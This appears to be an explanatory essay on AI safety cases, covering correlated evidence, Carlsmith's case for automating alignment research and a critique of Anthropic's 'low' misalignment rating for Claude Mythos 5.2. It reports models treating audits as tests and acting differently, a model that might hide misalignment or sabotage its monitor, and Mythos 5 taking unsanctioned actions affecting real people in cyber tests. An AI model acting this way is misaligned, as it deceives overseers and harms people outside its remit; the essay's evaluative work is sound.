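A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common structure with a main claim, arguments that connect it to smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim. This structure lets a reader see which claims lack evidence.

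They argue that the traditional safety case suits AI badly. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can list the ways its parts might fail, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so the argument becomes a comparison, such as "no worse than the existing system". A supplier may also update the model after the safety case is finished. The remedies they propose include reusable templates and continual updates to the safety case.

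A better template would not solve correlation, because the ten papers could still appear as ten separate branches of the argument, with their shared assumption repeated under each one or left out.

**Bayesian belief networks** can represent a shared assumption directly. A network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows from each statement to those it affects and probabilities that describe the effects. The ten-paper calculation is a small example, with arrows from "the model is safe" and "the assumption is true" to each of the ten results. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby to use these networks in safety cases.

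Someone still has to supply the 20%, and that figure affects the answer far more than anything in the papers does. The network also leaves out any assumption nobody has noticed. Large networks need many estimates, since a result that depends on ten yes-or-no assumptions can require 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination.

If a safety assessment relies on a small set of key studies, people can examine each study more closely, and there are fewer possible connections between them. But if an agent picks the studies, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of which ones matter.

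Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its accuracy would be the score. The score would measure how faithfully the new studies represent the original papers, but not whether those papers were right, so new studies that reproduced an error shared by the originals would still score well.

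### The case that automation can still work

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that safe automation has "a real shot" because people can evaluate much of alignment research fairly well. Making very capable AI safe may take an enormous amount of work, and human researchers are too slow and scarce to keep up if AI is speeding up capabilities research.

Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people judge them. In some research, they only have to check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and makes good predictions, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record at this. He thinks its record is much weaker in conceptual research, such as philosophy, where people can't rely on experiments or proofs and have to judge an argument by thinking about it.

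Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, so Carlsmith would automate that part first. Agents could then run large numbers of experiments on how to evaluate the rest, such as studies of how a model's behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they can't. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* similarly points out that many alignment tasks, such as debugging complex code and obtaining good training data, are typical of software engineering.

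Carlsmith adds that automated research can produce evidence of danger even if it never shows that a model is safe. Evidence of danger avoids much of the problem with combining findings, because one reproducible demonstration that a model sabotages its monitor could justify stopping a release without other papers to help interpret it.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replied that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. The reader's reasons were that capabilities research has objective measures, such as revenue, and can recover from failure.

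Bowkis and colleagues raise a more specific difficulty with the leading proposals for supervising work that people can't reliably judge. These proposals split a hard question into easier ones, but some of those still require judgement, and the proposals offer no satisfactory way to combine answers that are uncertain and correlated. Agents could instead practise on similar questions with known answers, but people can't confirm that the skill transfers to the hard question unless they can judge the answer.

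Carlsmith lists evaluation among the ways his plan could fail and calls failure "unfortunately plausible". His argument is convincing for individual experiments with clear outcomes, like those in Anthropic's study of automated researchers. It is weaker for the overall assessment, because success at running experiments is little evidence of skill at combining their results.

That skill can be partly tested. Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring how well agents predict sets of correlated events. An auditor could also give an agent ten reports that share a planted flaw and check whether its final estimate is closer to 83% or 99.998%.

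### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse. In the model's system card, which describes the model and its test results, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the relevant part of the card as a "delta", or change from an earlier assessment. The full argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, before this model existed.

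#### The argument

The August report treats risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. It divides misalignment into kinds, such as known and unknown, and breaks down the risk from each:

risk = chance that this kind exists × expected harm if it does × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Eight main claims support the rating. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately defeat Anthropic's oversight methods. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing about it. Claim 6 is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment does exist.

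Claim 3 combines four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models badly, a review of how Anthropic trained these models, and Anthropic's alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but the combined judgement is "very unlikely". This stronger judgement is reasonable only to the extent that the lines of evidence could fail independently. If a model could hide misalignment from its overseers, both the experience with earlier models and the test results would be much weaker evidence.

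Anthropic acknowledges in its report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The report also lists stronger covert capabilities than expected, and more awareness of being tested, among its limitations. Readers can therefore find the shared assumption, which is more than many assessments offer, but they can't tell how much the rating would change for a given probability that the assumption is false.

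The question is more pressing for the new model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools and found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating an audit as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the system card and objects that the card gives little or no information about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. More audits of the same kind would not answer the question.

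#### Whether the levels have definitions

The August report carefully defines misalignment and its varieties, but Mowshowitz, who went through its argument claim by claim, found no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk. He was inclined to call the risk "medium" in August, and tentatively agreed with "low" in November. Without definitions, nobody can tell whether he and Anthropic disagreed in August about the chance of a catastrophe or only about which label to use.

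Borrowing definitions from elsewhere doesn't help. US intelligence reports define "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "likely" as 55–80%. If "somewhat likely" means the same as "likely", safeguards would fail 20–45% of the time. Claims 3 and 6 would then imply a 1–9% chance of severe, unknown misalignment that safeguards fail to contain, before allowing for how much harm it would do. Anthropic probably has much smaller numbers in mind, but readers can't tell that from the wording.

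Little separates the levels of the rating, as its history shows. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which had "low" where the main text had "very low". The August report raised the rating to "low".

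Anthropic attributes the August change to increased uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute published its own results ten days before the August report came out. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs. The August report nevertheless says its arguments probably still support "very low".

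Raising a risk estimate makes sense when the argument behind it may be wrong, since the chance of such an error can account for most of the risk. But a rating of "low" could then mean either that the risk is higher than Anthropic had thought or that the evidence is weaker. Reporting the probability and the evidence grade separately would show which.

#### Whether anyone could check it later

The rating can't be scored because it gives no probability or deadline. A catastrophe would count heavily against it, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence for it. If "low" meant a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year and "medium" meant 10%, a year without a catastrophe would be 99% likely under "low" and 90% likely under "medium".

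Some of the claims beneath the rating are easier to test. For example, outside testers could plant harmful actions in Anthropic's records and count how many its monitors catch. An assessment could include a prediction about that test, as in this invented version:

> We estimate a 0.5% chance that misalignment in this model will contribute to a catastrophe within a year of its release. We grade the evidence for this judgement as very low, because most of it depends on the assumption that the model cannot hide harmful behaviour from our monitors. We estimate a 90% chance that the monitors will catch at least 150 of 200 harmful actions that outside testers plant before March 31. If they catch fewer than 100, we will raise our estimate of the risk to at least 2%. We do not claim that the monitors would catch kinds of sabotage the testers had not thought of.

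An auditor could score the 90% in April.
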